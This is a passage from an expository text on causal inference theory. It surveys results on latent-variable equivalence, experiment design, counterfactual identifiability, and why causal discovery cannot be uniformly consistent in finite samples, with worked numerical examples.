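Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2025), in *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables*, measured how common such cases are. They fixed the time order of the measured variables, so that arrows between them run only from earlier to later, and listed every way arrows and hidden common causes could connect them. They then grouped together the structures that can produce exactly the same passive data.

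| Measured variables | Structures | Classes | Classes that independences single out | Classes with inequality constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 7,296 | 1,253 to 1,444 | 114 | at least 85.2% |

If the order of the variables is known, the independences distinguish every graph when no variables are hidden, but with hidden variables they can't do so even for two measured variables. The earlier variable may affect the later one, the two may share a hidden cause, or both may be true, and each of these structures fits any correlation. With four measured variables, fewer than a tenth of the classes of equivalent structures have a set of independences that no other class shares. Algorithms such as PC and FCI, which use only independences, therefore usually cannot determine the class, even with unlimited data. The exact number of classes is unknown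 because nobody has yet worked out whether some of the four-variable structures are equivalent.

These figures probably overstate what better algorithms would gain in practice. Each class has equal weight, however plausible it is, and a class counts as missed even if the independences narrow the choice to two. Ansanelli and colleagues also note that most parameter choices give data far from an inequality's boundary. Such data would usually satisfy the inequality even if the true structure did not impose it.

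They also order the classes. One structure dominates another if it can produce all the data the other can. Data that rule out a structure therefore also rule out every structure it dominates, while data that fit a structure also fit every structure that dominates it. The saturated structures are at the top. They can produce any data at all, so passive data never rule them out. In one of them, a single hidden variable affects every measured variable, and there are no arrows among the measured variables. Even the Y-shaped pattern could come from one hidden variable behind X, V, Y and W, if its influences happened to produce exactly those independences.

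Preferring a lower structure therefore requires a further principle, such as faithfulness or Pearl's minimality principle. Pearl defends minimality by arguing that a structure that can fit fewer possible datasets is easier to falsify. Ansanelli and colleagues suggest fitting each structure to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. This test can favour a lower structure, because one that is too high in the order may fit chance fluctuations and so predict worse, but a higher structure may predict just as well.

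### Telling selection from a hidden cause

A direct effect, a hidden common cause and a selection rule can each produce any correlation between two variables. Carey and colleagues prove that interventions distinguish these three explanations if the same selection rule applies after the intervention.

| Explanation of the correlation between A and B | Set A and observe B | Set B and observe A |
|---|---|---|
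| A affects B | B changes | A does not change |
| Hidden common cause | B does not change | A does not change |
| Selection on a common effect | B changes in the sample | A changes in the sample |

In the last row's case, each variable can appear to affect the other. Suppose A and B are separate coin flips, and a study keeps only the cases where they match. If experimenters set A to heads, B is also heads in every remaining case, though nothing has affected B's coin. If the coins had matched because of a hidden common cause instead, B would still come up heads half the time when experimenters set A. Selection can be detected even with one variable. If experimenters assign a treatment to half of all people but find that two thirds of their sample received it, the treatment has affected who enters the sample.

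Carey and colleagues also give two larger graphs that passive data cannot distinguish but interventions can. Each has four measured variables and several hidden and selection variables. One of the rules behind this result concerns selection that depends on a group of variables whose causes, measured or hidden, act only within the group. If each variable in the group has some hidden source of variation, adding a hidden common cause of the whole group does not change the passive data that the graph can produce, because selection can already create any correlation that the new cause would.

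Sometimes an ordinary experiment is not enough, and researchers must record a variable's natural value before changing it. Suppose income affects whether people have a bank account and a phone, and having an account makes it easier to get a phone. Researchers open accounts for some people and then survey everyone they can reach by phone. Some poorer people now have phones and enter the survey, so a larger share of respondents report having had no account before the study. This increase would not occur if income affected phone ownership only through bank accounts. Carey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot distinguish these two cases by observing some people and intervening on others.

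Ancestral graphs, which FCI's output summarises, also lose information about selection. Carey and colleagues consider data on three yes/no variables in which exactly one is "yes" in each case, each a third of the time. Two structures can share an ancestral graph even though only one can produce these data. For instance, if the three variables are independent before selection, a single selection rule that depends on all three can produce the data, but separate rules that each depend on two cannot. To exclude cases where all three are "no", one of the pairwise rules would have to exclude every case where its two variables are both "no", including those where the third is "yes", which the data contain.

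Carey and colleagues give a complete criterion for when their most informative kind of experiment can distinguish two structures, but only a partial list of equivalences for passive data. Even when two structures are distinguishable, a particular data set may fit both. For example, if all the measured variables are independent, every structure fits unless the analyst assumes faithfulness.

### Many small studies

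Even when researchers have measured every relevant variable, the causal structure can remain ambiguous if no single study measured them all. Mayo-Wilson, in *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference*, gives the example of intelligence affecting grades and test scores, which both affect college admission. Intelligence has no direct effect on admission, but showing this requires conditioning on grades and test scores together. A study that measures only intelligence, grades and admission will find that intelligence still predicts admission among students with the same grades, because of its effect through test scores. A study that measures test scores but not grades has the same problem, because intelligence also affects admission through grades. So even if researchers study every set of three variables, the independences they find cannot rule out a direct effect, although a study of all four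 would.

Mayo-Wilson proves that this problem arises for some graphs however many variables there are. If studies cover every group of variables except the full set, two graphs that fit all the results can each contain at most one connection that the other lacks. The possible difference is larger when each study includes fewer variables. With n variables and at most k in each study, one graph can have (n − k + 1)(n − k)/2 connections that another graph fitting the same results lacks. For ten variables studied five at a time, that is 15 of the 45 possible connections.

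Studies of k variables lose no information if the true graph is sparse enough, with fewer than 2k − 2 connections. Studies of five variables are therefore enough for a graph with up to seven connections. But if k stays fixed while the number of variables grows, the proportion of graphs for which some information is lost approaches 100%. Like the earlier averages over all graphs, this proportion mostly reflects dense ones, and Mayo-Wilson does not establish how quickly it rises. In earlier work, Mayo-Wilson found the problem in real data on ventilators and blood oxygen in an intensive care unit.

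These theorems concern only conditional independences, and assumptions about the distribution can remove the problem. For example, if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, studies that each measure two variables in the same population, together covering every pair, provide all the covariances. They therefore contain as much information about the graph as a single study of all the variables.

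## Theorems on what experiments can and cannot settle

Experiments can settle much of what passive data leave open. If researchers set A by coin flip, they remove every arrow into A. Any correlation between A and B must then come from A's effect on B, provided A and B do not influence who enters the sample. The remaining practical questions are how many experiments it takes to recover a whole graph and what stays ambiguous after all of them.

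### The number of experiments

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) answer the first question for systems without hidden common causes, selection or feedback loops, assuming faithfulness and error-free independence tests. What an experiment reveals about two variables, V and W, depends on which of them it randomises.

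- Randomising V alone shows whether there is an arrow V → W. If there is none, W → V remains possible.
- Randomising neither shows whether an arrow connects them, but often not its direction.
- Randomising both shows nothing about the connection between them.

Researchers can determine the causal relation between any two variables by randomising each in turn while observing the other, or by randomising one of them in one experiment and observing both without intervening in another.

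If each experiment randomises a single variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify any causal graph with N variables, where N is at least three. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary, even if the researchers choose each experiment based on the earlier results. This happens when the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables and each variable they randomise is an effect of all those they have not yet randomised.

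Randomising many variables at once is much faster. For 16 variables, five rounds can replace 15 single-variable experiments. Each variable gets a different four-digit binary label, from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment independently randomises the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one of the four experiments randomises exactly one member. A fifth round, of passive observation, shows which pairs are connected. It is necessary because the variable labelled 1111 is randomised in all four experiments, which hides any arrow into it.

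The general bound is log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down if N is not a power of two. If equipment or ethics limits each experiment to randomising k variables, with k below N/2, the bound becomes (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂(k). For 16 variables randomised four at a time, the bound is seven experiments.

These are worst-case figures, and passive data can lower them by showing which pairs need no further test. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (Elrefaev and Pan, 2024) describes later work that ties the number of experiments to a colouring problem. If χ colours are needed to colour the variables so that no two connected ones match, about log₂(χ) experiments are enough on top of the passive data. A chain or a branching tree needs only two colours, so a single experiment that randomises every variable of one colour will orient all its lines, even with a thousand variables.

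### What hidden causes add to the cost

When hidden causes are possible, passive observation can no longer replace a second experiment on a pair of variables. Suppose randomising V doesn't change W, but the two are correlated when neither is randomised. Then W may affect V, or a hidden variable may affect both, and only randomising W can distinguish these possibilities.

In *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020) assume that each hidden variable affects exactly two measured ones. They prove that finding out which variables affect which, directly or through others, requires randomising each member of every pair in some experiment that doesn't randomise the other. For 16 variables, this adds one experiment. Randomising one variable at a time takes 16 experiments instead of 15, and randomising many at a time takes six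 instead of five. Six are enough because there are 20 ways to choose three experiments out of six, so each variable can be randomised in a different set of three. Each member of any pair is then randomised in at least one experiment where the other is not.

Learning which effects are direct can require far more experimentation. The employment agency's letter, for example, affects whether people attend a course, while unmeasured motivation affects both attendance and employment. Comparing people with the same attendance would not show whether the letter also affects employment in some other way, because attendance is a collider between the letter and motivation. The agency would have to assign both letters and attendance at random and see whether employment still varied with the letters.

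Addanki and colleagues handle such colliders by intervening on them. If there are at most τ of these colliders between any two variables, the number of experiments needed for n variables grows no faster than nτ log n + n log n. Addanki and colleagues also construct graphs for which any plan fixed in advance needs a number of experiments proportional to n, so the logarithmic saving disappears. The task is easier in linear systems, where, according to Elrefaev and Pan, randomising each member of every pair while observing the other is enough to recover the arrows among the measured variables, even with hidden causes, feedback loops and effects that cancel out.

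### Soft interventions

The agency's letter is a soft intervention on attendance. It changes how likely people are to attend, but motivation still influences whether they do. Elrefaev and Pan call such interventions parametric and recommend them when fixing a variable would be impractical or unethical.

Without hidden causes, soft interventions can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose researchers give every variable its own random nudge, record the nudges, and know that each one directly affects only its target. They can apply all the nudges in the same experiment because none of them removes an arrow. If two variables V and W are joined by a line, V is a collider between its own nudge and W when W affects V, but not when V affects W. The collider rule of the PC algorithm therefore orients every line after one experiment.

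Even with hidden causes, the nudges show which variables affect which, since V's nudge is correlated with W only if V affects W. But a nudge cannot hold an intermediate variable fixed. By encouraging attendance, the agency cannot learn what effect the letter would have if attendance stayed the same, unless it makes a further assumption, such as linearity. Gentle nudges also produce small changes, which take large samples to detect.

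### The limit that no experiment on the measured variables removes

*Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) shows exactly what remains ambiguous when researchers can do anything to the measured variables, regardless of cost, but cannot intervene on the hidden ones. In the most informative experiment, researchers go through the measured variables in time order, recording the value each would naturally have taken and then setting it to a chosen value. In a drug trial, they would ask participants whether they would take the drug, then assign it at random.

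Even this experiment cannot distinguish two structures that reduce to the same marginalised graph (mDAG), a kind of graph Robin Evans introduced in 2016, but it can distinguish any two that reduce to different mDAGs. The reduction has three steps.

1. For each hidden variable that has causes, draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects.
2. Delete the arrows into that hidden variable.
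3. Delete any hidden variable that affects only one measured variable, or whose effects are all effects of another remaining hidden variable.

What remains is a set of arrows among the measured variables and a list of the groups that share a hidden common cause.

In the structure A → L → B with L → C, only L is hidden. Step 1 adds A → B and A → C. Step 2 deletes A → L, which leaves L as a common cause of B and C that A does not affect. Step 3 deletes nothing. The steps give the same result for a second structure, in which A affects B and C directly and a separate hidden variable H also affects B and C.

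The equations show why no experiment can help. Let e be the noise in L, and suppose the first structure has these equations:

L = A + e,  B = 2L + noise,  C = L + noise

Substituting for L gives

B = 2A + 2e + noise,  C = A + e + noise

These are equations for the second structure, with e in the role of H. Suppose e is 0.5 for some individual and researchers set A to 4. In the first structure, L is 4.5, so B is 9 plus noise and C is 4.5 plus noise. The second structure gives the same values of B and C without L. In both structures, setting B or C affects no other measured variable. The equations agree for every individual and every setting of A, B and C, so neither a larger sample nor a better-designed experiment on these variables could distinguish the two structures.

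The two structures imply different results if someone could act on the hidden variable. Holding L fixed would stop A from affecting B and C, whereas holding H fixed would not. In the second structure, something could also weaken A's effect on B without changing its effect on C, while in the first, any change in how A affects L would alter both effects. These differences matter when the hidden variable is what we want to learn about, as when L stands for a person's values and B and C for her choices.

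Step 3 is harmless for a similar reason. If H affects B, C and D while another hidden variable K affects only B and C, we can remove K and let H consist of two numbers, one of which replaces K and does not affect D. But three hidden causes that each affect a different pair cannot replace one cause of all three. For example, three coins that always match each other need a cause common to all of them, so the mDAG lists groups of any size, not just pairs.

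The theorem also shows that experiments can separate all 72 structures on three time-ordered variables. Passive data can only sort them into 15 classes.

Experiments can separate two structures if some possible results would fit one but not the other, though the actual results may fit both. As with passive data, a structure that contains all of another's arrows and shared causes can produce any results the smaller one can, so preferring the smaller one still requires an assumption such as faithfulness.

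### When the hidden variable can take few values

The equivalence holds only if hidden variables may take any number of values. Limiting that number can restore some information. Suppose that L, B and C in the example are yes/no variables and that researchers can set A to low, medium or high. These are invented results from such an experiment.

| A | Share of cases with B | Share of cases with C |
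|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 20% |

If A acts only through L, changing A can only change the proportion of cases in which L is "yes". Each value of L fixes the chances of B and C, so the three rows must lie on a straight line when plotted. They do not, which rules out a two-valued L. The second structure can produce the same results because A affects B and C separately.

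If L may take three values, it can copy A, and the first structure fits again. Ruling out that structure therefore depends entirely on the limit on L, and because nobody has measured L, the limit has to come from other knowledge. Rows that lay on a line would have been some evidence for a two-valued L, but the second structure could also have produced them.

Ansanelli and colleagues also assume that the measured variables have a fixed time order. This excludes lasting characteristics such as a person's health and exercise habits, which can influence each other. They leave open whether sending a different value of a variable to each of its effects would help, though they expect it would not.

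### Setting a variable to only one value

Researchers can often set a variable to only one value. For example, they may ask people to stop smoking but not to start. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that such one-value interventions can distinguish the same causal structures as the most informative experiments, provided researchers intervene on every combination of variables while observing the rest.

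Smoking and a disease illustrate the two-variable case. Suppose 30% of people smoke, and 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers develop the disease, so 9.5% of all people develop it. A programme then prevents everyone in a random sample from smoking.

- If smoking affects the disease and there is no hidden common cause, 5% of the sample will develop it.
- If a hidden cause explains the whole correlation, the figure will stay at 9.5%.
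- If the figure is 7%, neither explanation is enough by itself. The would-be smokers must have had a risk of about 11.7% without smoking, which is higher than other people's and lower than the 20% they would have had as smokers.

Nobody had to start smoking for the researchers to learn this.

The results of different experiments have to be analysed together. Evans had concluded that some structures with different mDAGs are indistinguishable when researchers may either observe or set each variable but not both. According to Ansanelli and colleagues, he reached this conclusion by considering each experiment separately. Suppose A, B and C always match in passive data, and B and C still match after researchers set A. A hidden cause of all three explains both results. A structure without such a cause might explain the passive data by having B copy A, but B would then stop matching C once researchers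 set A. That structure could explain each result with a separate set of equations, but no single set would explain both.

The proof uses every combination of variables, which is 16 combinations for four variables and 65,536 for 16 variables. It shows that this kind of information is enough in principle. Whether a much smaller set of experiments would also be enough is an open problem.

### What a trial shows about individuals

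Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to the same person under different conditions. Some of them cannot be answered even with a causal graph and the results of every possible experiment. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a randomised trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. Two very different models predict exactly these results.

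| Type of patient | Share if nobody is affected | Share if half are helped and half harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 50% |

The two models disagree about a patient who received the treatment and did not recover. Under the first, she would not have recovered without it either, but under the second she certainly would have. The trial cannot show which model is right, because it shows how many people recover under each condition but never both outcomes for the same person. Testing her both with and without the treatment would help only if nothing relevant about her changed in between. If a measured trait, such as a gene, predicted who was helped, comparing subgroups in the trial could distinguish the models.

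The ambiguity about individuals is smaller when the average effect is large, but it usually remains. Suppose 90% of patients recover with treatment and 20% without it, so that the arrow from treatment to recovery is beyond doubt. The share who recover only because of the treatment is at least 90% − 20% = 70%, and at most 80%, since only 80% fail to recover without treatment. Between 0% and 10% are therefore harmed, meaning they would recover only without treatment, and the trial cannot narrow that range.

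### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this situation is typical. They divide causal questions into Judea Pearl's three levels: what we can infer from observing, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if things had been different. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. So for almost every model, there is another that gives the same result for every experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual question.

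As in the defence of faithfulness, "almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. One exception is a system in which Y always copies X. For example, if everyone recovers with treatment and nobody does without it, the treatment must have made the difference for each patient. Such exceptions exist when inferring counterfactuals from experiments, but not when inferring experimental results from passive data.

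Bareinboim and colleagues prove the result for counterfactuals by altering a model slightly. They pick two states of the unmeasured background factors that lead to different responses, and swap those responses with a small probability. The proportion of people with each outcome stays the same in every experiment, but the combinations of outcomes that individuals would have under different conditions change.

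The theorem still leaves some counterfactual questions answerable. In another of their examples, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that indicates resistance to the disease. Medical records show how many patients survive under the doctors' choices, and a trial shows how many would survive if everyone or no one took the drug. Together they give the following survival rates:

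| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors treat (29%) | 74% (records) | 60% (calculated) |
| Those the doctors leave untreated (71%) | 5% (calculated) | 32% (records) |
| Everyone | 25% (trial) | 40% (trial) |

Each calculated figure is the value that makes the average across the two groups match the trial result. The figures are counterfactual, since they describe how treated patients would have fared without the drug and untreated patients with it. They show that the doctors chose well, although giving the drug to everyone would do great harm. An experiment could measure these figures directly by recording each doctor's choice before randomising the drug.

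In the model, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. But the records and the trial are consistent with any figure from 0% to about 7%, because they do not show whether the few untreated patients who would survive with the drug are among those who died.

Narrowing such a range to a single figure requires an assumption about individuals. A common one is monotonicity, which in a medical trial means that the treatment harms nobody. If monotonicity holds, the treatment affected nobody in the trial where half recovered either way, and it helped exactly 70% of people in the trial with recovery rates of 90% and 20%. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes monotonicity as an assumption because no trial can measure the share of people harmed. A trial could refute monotonicity by finding that fewer people recover with treatment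 than without, but finding that more people recover would not confirm it.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a more general result. Any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments is statistically unverifiable, even if we know the time order of the variables. The assumption might be true, and biology or common sense might support it, but experimental data on the same variables could never establish it.

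*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore proposes keeping the two parts of a model separate. The analyst estimates the experimental distributions from data, then explicitly states an assumption about how each individual's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it. In the trial with equal recovery rates, three different assumptions fit the data equally well. If the patients who would do best with treatment would also do best without it, the treatment affects nobody. If the reverse is true, it helps half of the patients and harms the other half. If the two outcomes are independent, it helps a quarter and harms a quarter.

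## Theorems on finite samples

The theorems so far assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly. A finite sample only approximates it, and in a small sample a correlation of 0.01 is hard to tell from zero. So even when the exact distribution identifies a causal graph, recovering the graph may take a very large sample, and the analyst may have no way to tell whether the sample is large enough.

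### Converging without knowing when

A method can have two kinds of guarantee as the sample grows. Let error(M, n) be the probability that the method gives a wrong answer from n observations when M is the true model.

- Pointwise consistency: for each model M, error(M, n) approaches zero as n grows.
- Uniform consistency: the largest error(M, n) across all models approaches zero as n grows.

Under pointwise consistency, every model has a sample size beyond which errors are rare, but that size depends on which model is true, which the analyst doesn't know. Under uniform consistency, one sample size works for all models. Both definitions let a method answer "no conclusion", as long as it doesn't always do so. When the question is whether an effect is zero, uniform consistency also ignores non-zero effects below some chosen size.

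*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proved that causal discovery from observational data can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent, even if faithfulness holds. In the paper's main example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is a hidden common cause. If X and Y are independent, faithfulness implies that smoking does not affect the disease. If X and Y are dependent, Z might be the reason, so the method draws no conclusion.

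Suppose that all three variables have variance 1 and that

X = 0.9Z + noise,  Y = bX − 0.8Z + noise

The correlation between X and Y is then b − 0.72. Faithfulness rules out b = 0.72, where the effect of smoking and the influence of Z cancel exactly. It allows b = 0.73, where smoking has a strong effect but the correlation is only 0.01. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a small correlation ρ if the sample size is about

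n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/ρ)²

For ρ = 0.01, the test needs about 78,000 people. With 1,000 people, it has a 6% chance of detecting the correlation, so the method would usually conclude that smoking has no effect. If b is 0.721, the correlation is 0.001 and the test needs 7.8 million people. For every sample size, some faithful model is close enough to cancellation to make the method fail.

The same thing can happen without a hidden cause. If X raises W by 0.3 through Y and lowers it by 0.29 directly, the correlation between X and W is again 0.01, and PC will probably delete the line between them unless the sample is very large.

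Two models with very different effects can produce almost the same data, so a better test would not solve the problem. Robins and colleagues prove the result for every possible method. They also prove it for the direction of an arrow when there are no hidden causes. In the PC example, where the true graph is X → Z ← Y and Z → W, no estimate of the effect of Z on W is uniformly consistent, because a graph with the arrow W → Z can match the data arbitrarily closely. Measuring more variables does not help either if hidden causes are possible. The Y-shaped pattern therefore guarantees an unconfounded effect when it holds in the exact distribution, but not when it is found in a sample of any particular size.

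In these examples, no procedure can produce confidence intervals that cover the true effect 95% of the time in every model and also eventually exclude the wrong values. Randomised experiments avoid the problem because they make the effect an ordinary difference between two groups, and uniformly consistent tests exist for such differences.

A Bayesian analyst might treat near-cancellations as improbable. If she gives each graph a fixed prior probability and puts a smooth prior on its coefficients, the models that could still mislead her become less probable as the sample grows, and her conclusions converge. But if she thinks it very unlikely, relative to the sample size, that there is no hidden common cause, the data may never settle the question, and her confidence then depends on her prior judgement about hidden causes.

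### How common near-cancellations are

Zhang and Spirtes proposed a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness, to restore uniform consistency in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). Under this assumption, every partial correlation (the correlation between two variables after adjusting for others) is either zero because the graph requires it or larger than λ in absolute value.

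Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible coefficients the assumption excludes in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012). They generated random linear Gaussian graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, and drew every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. The share that violated the assumption was nearly 100% for λ = 0.1, about 90% for λ = 0.01 and about 70% for λ = 0.001. By the formula above, even with 78,000 observations, about 90% of these models would have at least one dependence that a test has at most an 80% chance of detecting.

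The shares are high because each partial correlation is a polynomial in the coefficients and is zero on a surface in coefficient space. Although these surfaces have no volume, the regions near them do, and a graph with many routes between variables has many such surfaces. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds for several shapes of graph. The bounds below are for ten variables and λ = 0.01.

| Shape of the graph | Share of coefficient settings that violate the assumption |
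|---|---|
| Tree with all arrows pointing away from the root | At least 9% |
| Single ring, ignoring the direction of the arrows | At least 37% |
| One cause that affects one outcome through eight separate intermediates | More than 99.9% |

Large effects help only in the simpler graphs. Excluding weak coefficients greatly reduces the share for trees but barely changes it for the third shape, because strong effects along different paths can still cancel.

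These percentages overstate the risk to any single conclusion, because a model counts as a violation even if only one of its many partial correlations is close to zero, and that one may make PC miss only one line. PC also doesn't need every partial correlation to be large, although the share of violations was only slightly lower when Uhler and colleagues counted just the correlations needed to find the lines. The percentages also depend on drawing coefficients uniformly. Violations are more common if real coefficients cluster near zero and less common if most are large. Random draws also leave out systems that cancel disturbances on purpose, as people often do.

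### Why independence is hard to test

The figure of 78,000 assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise, which make independence equivalent to zero correlation. Testing conditional independence is much harder without such assumptions. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test falsely reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

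This is because the later digits of a continuous variable can contain information that is hard to detect. Suppose that coffee drinking and poor sleep are dependent among people of the same age. A second population could look the same, except that the digits of each person's age beyond the tenth decimal place encode how much coffee they drink. Exact age then determines coffee consumption, so coffee and sleep are independent given exact age. A test cannot check for every possible code. If it reports dependence at most 5% of the time in all populations like the second, it can report dependence at most 5% of the time in the first population too.

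Ordinary independence is easier to test than conditional independence. An analyst can shuffle the values of Y among the cases to see what the data would look like if X and Y were independent. When Z has only a few values, the analyst can shuffle Y separately within each group of cases that share a value of Z, but when Z is continuous, there may be no two cases with exactly the same value.

*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that no conditional independence test is even pointwise consistent across all continuous distributions. Suppose a test's rate of falsely reporting dependence eventually falls to 5% or less for each independent distribution, though the sample size required may vary. For some dependent distributions, its chance of detecting the dependence will stay barely above 5%, however large the sample. Unlike the tests in Shah and Peters's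 theorem, some tests of this kind have at least a little power against every dependence, and their power approaches 100% for dependences above a chosen strength. PC's usual guarantee of convergence therefore requires an assumption about the distributions as well as about the graph.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several such assumptions: a known type of distribution, a known distribution of X given Z, restrictions on its shape, and smoothness, meaning that the distribution changes only gradually with Z. Smoothness rules out the coded ages and is plausible for many measured quantities. Shah and Peters propose predicting X and Y separately from Z and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. This test controls false reports if both predictions are accurate enough, but it misses dependences that leave the errors uncorrelated.

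Hidden codes are probably not the problem in most real analyses. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) studied a popular test and traced its false reports largely to errors in estimating how the variables depend on Z. How finely the test compares values of Z is important for detecting real dependence, but choosing this setting for greater power also tends to produce more false reports.

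### Non-Gaussian noise and hidden causes

LiNGAM can find causal directions without assuming faithfulness, but it also lacks uniform consistency. *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Confounders* (Genin, 2021) distinguishes three levels of guarantee. At every level, a method may suspend judgement without this counting as an error.

| Level | Finds the right direction eventually | Limits the chance of a wrong direction at every sample size | Gives the required sample size in advance | Where LiNGAM reaches it |
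|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly decidable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nowhere, under its usual assumptions |
| Decidable | Yes | Yes | No | No hidden common causes |
| Decidable in the limit | Yes | No | No | Hidden common causes possible, faithfulness assumed |

Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson proved the middle row's result in 2020, and in 2021 Genin proved that hidden causes reduce the guarantee to the lowest level. The 2021 proof uses two models with opposite arrows. Let U₁ and U₂ be non-Gaussian and G₁ and G₂ be Gaussian with equal variance, all independent of one another.

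- Model A: X = U₁ + G₁ + G₂, and Y = X + U₂ + G₁ − G₂
- Model B: Y = U₁ + U₂ + 2G₁, and X = Y − (1 − 1/m)U₂ − G₁ + G₂

In model A, X affects Y and there is no hidden common cause, because the sum and difference of two such Gaussian variables are independent. In model B, Y affects X, and U₂ and G₁ are hidden causes of both. Substituting for Y in model B gives X = U₁ + G₁ + G₂ + U₂/m, which differs from X in model A only by U₂/m. Y is the same in both models. (Genin also adds a small non-Gaussian part to G₁ and G₂ in model B, so that it satisfies the LiNGAM assumptions.)

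Any method that eventually finds the right direction must, at some sample size, be very likely to report X → Y if model A is true. But if m is large enough, samples of that size from model B look almost the same as samples from model A, so the method is also very likely to report X → Y when the arrow runs the other way. More data would eventually correct the mistake, but the analyst cannot know whether she has enough. A similar problem occurs in linear Gaussian models without hidden causes. Genin reports that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson showed in 2010 that for any consistent method, some model makes it switch repeatedly between confident right and wrong answers as the sample grows.

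Model B is contrived, because U₂'s direct effect on X almost cancels its effect through Y and some of the noise is almost Gaussian. Genin suggests that excluding either feature could restore the limit on errors. A third option is to assume that no noise term contains a Gaussian part. Genin considers this about as plausible as the original assumption of non-Gaussian noise. Knowing the exact number of hidden variables would also make the opposite causal directions distinguishable, but analysts rarely know it.

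### Finding a set that separates two variables

Even with error-free tests, PC must find a set of variables that makes an unconnected pair independent. Feigenbaum, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Unlikelihood of D-Separation* that such sets are rare in large random graphs. They place n variables in order, draw an arrow from each earlier variable to each later one with probability p, and pick an unconnected pair. They then add each remaining variable to the conditioning set with probability one half.

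A third variable is connected to both members of the pair with probability p². If it is a collider between them, the set must leave it out, and otherwise the set must include it. A random set makes the right choice half the time, so the chance that it separates the pair is at most

(1 − p²/2)ⁿ⁻²

This is about two in a million for p = 0.5 and 100 variables, and about two in a billion for p = 0.2 and 1,000 variables.

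PC improves on this search by starting with small sets of neighbouring variables, but in dense graphs small sets rarely separate two variables. With p = 0.2 and 1,000 variables, about 40 lie on two-step routes between the first and last, and a separating set must contain all of them. Tests that condition on 40 variables usually perform badly, and searching through larger sets takes exponentially longer. In the published version of the paper, Feigenbaum, Arpit and colleagues (2024) conclude that methods like PC usually either report many false connections or take exponential time, except on extremely sparse graphs.

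That exception matters because the bound does not approach zero if each variable keeps a fixed average number of neighbours as the graph grows. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies sparse random graphs with random interventions on single variables, and finds that the share of arrows left without a direction varies less from graph to graph as the number of variables grows. This makes the share more predictable, but it can still be large. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that researchers in epidemiology and finance often consider sparsity unrealistic.

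### Settling for less

Since uniform consistency is impossible, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, ask what the best achievable guarantee is. They consider categorical variables with no hidden causes, and show that a method can satisfy three conditions together:

- It converges to the right equivalence class for almost all models.
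- No other method converges for all the same models and more.
- Where it converges, a low chance of error stays low if the probabilities change slightly while the graph stays the same.

They prove that any method with all three properties converges whenever faithfulness holds. This gives a reason to design algorithms for faithful models without assuming that the true model is one of them. The theorem doesn't help an analyst with 1,000 observations decide whether to trust a result, because the size of the region in which the error stays low depends on the unknown model.

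*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) argues that pointwise consistency is easy to achieve and compatible with poor results in real samples. It also questions the special status of faithfulness. An alternative, covariance-faithfulness, requires partial correlations to be zero if and only if the graph implies independence. Like faithfulness, it identifies the equivalence class, and it can hold for nonlinear and non-Gaussian systems. Because it needs only correlations, it avoids the difficulty of testing independence in general. But neither assumption implies the other, and near-cancellations remain a problem for both.

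Other methods weaken the faithfulness assumption but give a less complete answer. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) retains uniform consistency under a weaker condition than strong faithfulness, but Uhler and colleagues point out that the estimator returns "undecidable" in some cases. Ni describes methods that can work under assumptions weaker than faithfulness by building a graph for each possible order of the variables and choosing the one with the fewest arrows. Ni also reports that PC itself is consistent in sparse Gaussian graphs with many variables if the relevant dependences are strong enough.

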